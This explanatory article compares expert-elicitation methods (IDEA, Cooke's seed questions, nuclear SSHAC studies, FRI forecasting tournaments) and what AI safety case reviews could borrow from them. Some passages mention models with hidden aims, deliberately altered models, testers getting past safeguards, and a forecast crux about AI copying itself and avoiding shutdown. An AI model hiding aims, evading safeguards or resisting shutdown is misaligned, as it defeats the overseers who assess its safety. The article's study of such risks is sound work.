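Averaging seems to have helped more than discussion. The typical group's average before discussion was more accurate than the typical individual's estimate after it. When individuals changed a best estimate, they usually got closer to the truth about two times in three, but changes in a group's average brought it closer only 52% of the time. The rise from 69% to 77% amounts to one more question out of 13.

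The discussion was most useful for correcting misunderstandings. One participant first estimated 60 starfish per survey tow, then realised the mistake and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. But Hemming and colleagues had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from people thinking again.

They also found that averaging the answers of all 58 people worked no better than averaging those of a group of five to nine. Neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted who would be accurate. A regulator that picks one reviewer for their eminence may therefore be giving up accuracy.

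### Why less spread is not the same as more accuracy

Panels often report how much closer their members' estimates became. In *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, for example, experts used IDEA to judge how well African animals and plants survive under different land uses. After discussion, the experts' scores became less spread out for 85% of the animal estimates and 88% of the plant estimates. The researchers had expected some convergence because discussion helps people interpret the questions in the same way. But convergence doesn't show whether the scores moved towards the truth.

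Suppose a safeguard fails 8% of the time, and four reviewers estimate its failure rate at 1%, 2%, 3% and 10%, for an average of 4%. After a discussion, the fourth reviewer gives in and the estimates become 1.5%, 2%, 2% and 2.5%. The gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from nine percentage points to one, but the average has fallen to 2%, further from the true 8%. A report that described only the narrower gap would make it look as if the discussion had improved the estimates.

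Forecasts about AI show that groups can agree and still be wrong. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records at predicting world events. The two groups disagreed widely about the chance of human extinction from AI but often agreed about near-term AI progress. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of when an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists predicted 2030 and the superforecasters predicted 2035, but AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. A compromise between the two dates would have been less accurate than the specialists' forecast.

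A September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. This doesn't show that they underestimated the risk of extinction, since someone can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right about the danger. But two groups with very different outlooks made the same mistake, so a panel with diverse members still needs some check on its accuracy.

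### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, built such a check into his method for combining experts' judgements. The organisers add "seed questions", whose answers they know or will soon know but the experts don't. For each question, experts give a median estimate and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The organisers score the answers to the seed questions and use the scores to weight each expert's answers to the questions they actually want answered.

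Experts score highly if they are well calibrated and give narrow ranges. If there are ten seed questions, one reviewer's 90% ranges might contain the true answer nine times, as expected, while another's contain it only four times. If the second reviewer's ranges each had a 90% chance of being right, a result that bad would happen about once in 7,000 attempts. The method would give this reviewer almost no weight, regardless of their confidence or reputation.

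The weights can change the result a great deal. If two reviewers put the chance of a failure at 2% and 10%, a plain average gives 6%. If the first has three times the weight of the second, the result is 4%. The reviewers still disagree, but the panel has a reason to lean towards one of them.

Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies in which weighting experts by performance further improved group judgements. A fair test has to score the panel on questions that the organisers did not use to set the weights, because otherwise the method gets credit for favouring experts already known to have done well on those questions.

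Good seed questions would be hard to write for an AI safety case. A panel could predict how a model will score on a test nobody has run yet, or how many hours outside testers will need to get past a safeguard, and the answers would be known within days. But a reviewer who predicts test scores well may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a model has hidden aims. Weights based on these predictions would be most useful for claims that resemble the seed questions and could mislead on the rest.

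### How US nuclear sites assess earthquake hazards

Panels that estimate the risk of rare earthquakes also can't check their answers. In the 1980s, two large studies used experts to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. The studies' average results differed significantly, as did the judgements of individual experts within each study. The NRC, the US Department of Energy and an industry research body then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to develop a better method. The committee published its guidelines in 1997, and the current version is the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

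The SSHAC process separates people who argue for a view from people who judge it:

- Resource experts present data impartially, including its limitations.
- Proponent experts argue for a particular model and defend it against questions.
- Evaluators question the proponents, decide which models are defensible, and give each a weight.
- A peer review panel follows the work throughout and checks whether the evaluators have justified their choices.

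An evaluator may argue for their own model, but must tell everyone that they are switching roles and then go back to judging impartially. The NRC says evaluators in this position have sometimes revealed weaknesses in their own models, or even proposed that the team not use them.

The evaluators try to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the range gives the highest and lowest defensible values, and the body describes how likely the values in between are. For example, one defensible model might put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 10,000, and another at 1 in 2,000. If the evaluators weight them 60% and 40%, the average is about 1 in 3,800. If a regulator receives the models and weights as well as the average, it can see that the second model contributes over three-quarters of the estimated risk and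 can ask whether that model is right.

The evaluators must leave out any model they think is indefensible and explain why. They may not give it a tiny weight just to keep its supporters happy. This avoids a false show of openness, but the most serious disagreements may then be about what counts as defensible.

There are four levels of study:

| Level | How the evaluators work |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small team relies mainly on existing information |
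| 2 | The team also contacts proponents of different models |
| 3 | Teams question experts at formal workshops, and the peer review panel attends |
| 4 | A panel of expert evaluators makes separate assessments, which a facilitator combines |

A Level 3 study has three workshops, on the data, the competing models and the evaluators' preliminary results, and can take years. A study of Spanish nuclear sites was already under way when the NRC published its guidelines in October 2018, and was due to finish in 2020. Diablo Canyon, the Californian plant in Peck's dispute, had a Level 3 study of its earthquake sources in 2015.

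The process includes a precaution against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. Analysts can show early results relative to a baseline, without the absolute values, so the evaluators learn which assumptions matter but not whether the plant would pass. METR and Anthropic could have used something similar when they estimated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, because an analyst who knows that a threshold is 2 may stop looking for errors once the estimate comes out at 1.97.

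The process's biggest weakness is that nobody can test whether it has captured the right range of views. The NRC accepts this and relies on the panel to confirm that the evaluators followed the process and justified their choices. A careful team could do both and still miss the model that turns out to be right. The NRC expects higher-level studies to be more likely to capture the full range, because they involve more experts and more interaction between them. To find out whether the process has solved the problem of the 1980s, someone would have to give the same site to two separate panels and compare their results.

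The peer review panel has its own problems. Its members attend throughout, so they can point out a missing model while there is time to add it, but they may also become attached to work they helped shape. The panel's chair must also produce a consensus view and keep comments that reflect only a member's personal scientific curiosity out of the formal record. A chair could easily mistake a dissenter's serious objection for curiosity. Removing disagreement from the review seems inconsistent with preserving it among the earthquake models.

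### Eight weeks of debate about AI risk

After the 2022 tournament, some readers thought the two sides had disagreed about extinction because they had not engaged properly with each other's arguments. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study.

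The participants debated in an online forum and in mostly moderated video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
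|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small movement was partly due to events outside the study. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, because each could describe the other's best arguments well.

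Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold to 1%, but the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of that conclusion. The researchers calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

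The sceptics could not have expected to change their forecasts much. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. A dramatic event could still change their minds, but they would have to consider it unlikely in advance.

Different questions would have moved each group:

| Group | What would change its median forecast | New forecast |
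|---|---|---|
| Worried | Most of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 6% |
| Worried | A lasting war between major powers | 40% |
| Worried | A widely accepted theoretical solution to aligning AI with human aims | 2% |
| Sceptics | The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 1% |
| Sceptics | AI deliberately swings a democratic election on its own | 1% |

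For each group, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This may be sensible, since those people would presumably have learned something new. But it means that five reviewers who all trust the same researcher may provide little more evidence than one. Faster economic growth and a legal requirement to test AI models, which people often bring up in these debates, would not have changed the view of the median member of either group.

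The groups agreed much more when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, with a median of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous and whether it could kill nearly everyone. They also had different starting points. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that many species died out after humans arrived. *Why They Disagree*, a later working paper about AI risk debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise traces the dispute over extinction to different beliefs about cause and effect.

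The study had only 22 participants, and FRI chose them because they disagreed so strongly. People also have little new evidence to share on a question about 2100. Reviewers of a safety case usually consider one model over a few months, so they may find it easier to change each other's minds. They may not need to if their different estimates support the same decision. One sceptic wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying is 1% or 25%.

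### What a safety case review could borrow

A review that lasts a few weeks is too short for a full Level 3 study, but it could use parts of each method. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes something similar for scientific journals, with reviewers following IDEA's steps. It notes that IDEA has helped groups predict which research findings will hold up when others repeat the work. Judging a safety case is probably more like making those predictions than like counting starfish.

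Some of the costs below come from the reef trial and the FRI study, and the others are rough guesses.

| Feature | Cost in time and people |
|---|---|
| Private estimates before and after discussion | A few hours for each reviewer. Recruiting 10 to 12 people should leave enough if some drop out |
| Discussion with a facilitator | Ten days by email, or a two-day workshop |
| Seed questions | Several days to write, and an hour or two for each reviewer to answer |
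| Separate proponents and evaluators | Two or three proponents for a day or two, and evaluators for the whole review |
| Forecasts on possible cruxes | About ten hours for each reviewer |

Private first estimates take the least effort of these and are the easiest to justify. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case already wrote down their doubts separately before discussing them. They could also have recorded a probability or range for each main claim at that stage and again at the end. Readers would then see who had changed their estimates and why. The reef trial took five weeks, mostly by email, so a panel could fit this into a short review.

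Using separate proponents would take more care. The developer's staff are the obvious people to defend the safety case, but someone with access to the same evidence would also need to argue that it fails. Otherwise the evaluators would hear only from people who had worked on the case for months, and would have to work out the opposing arguments themselves.

Judging by the medians, the FRI participants spent around 1,200 hours in total, nearly twice the effort that went into the review of DeepMind's case. Most of a safety panel's cruxes could take much less effort to find, because the developer can often settle them during the review. If two reviewers disagree about whether a test would catch a dangerous model, they can each predict how many deliberately altered models the test will catch, and the developer can then run it.
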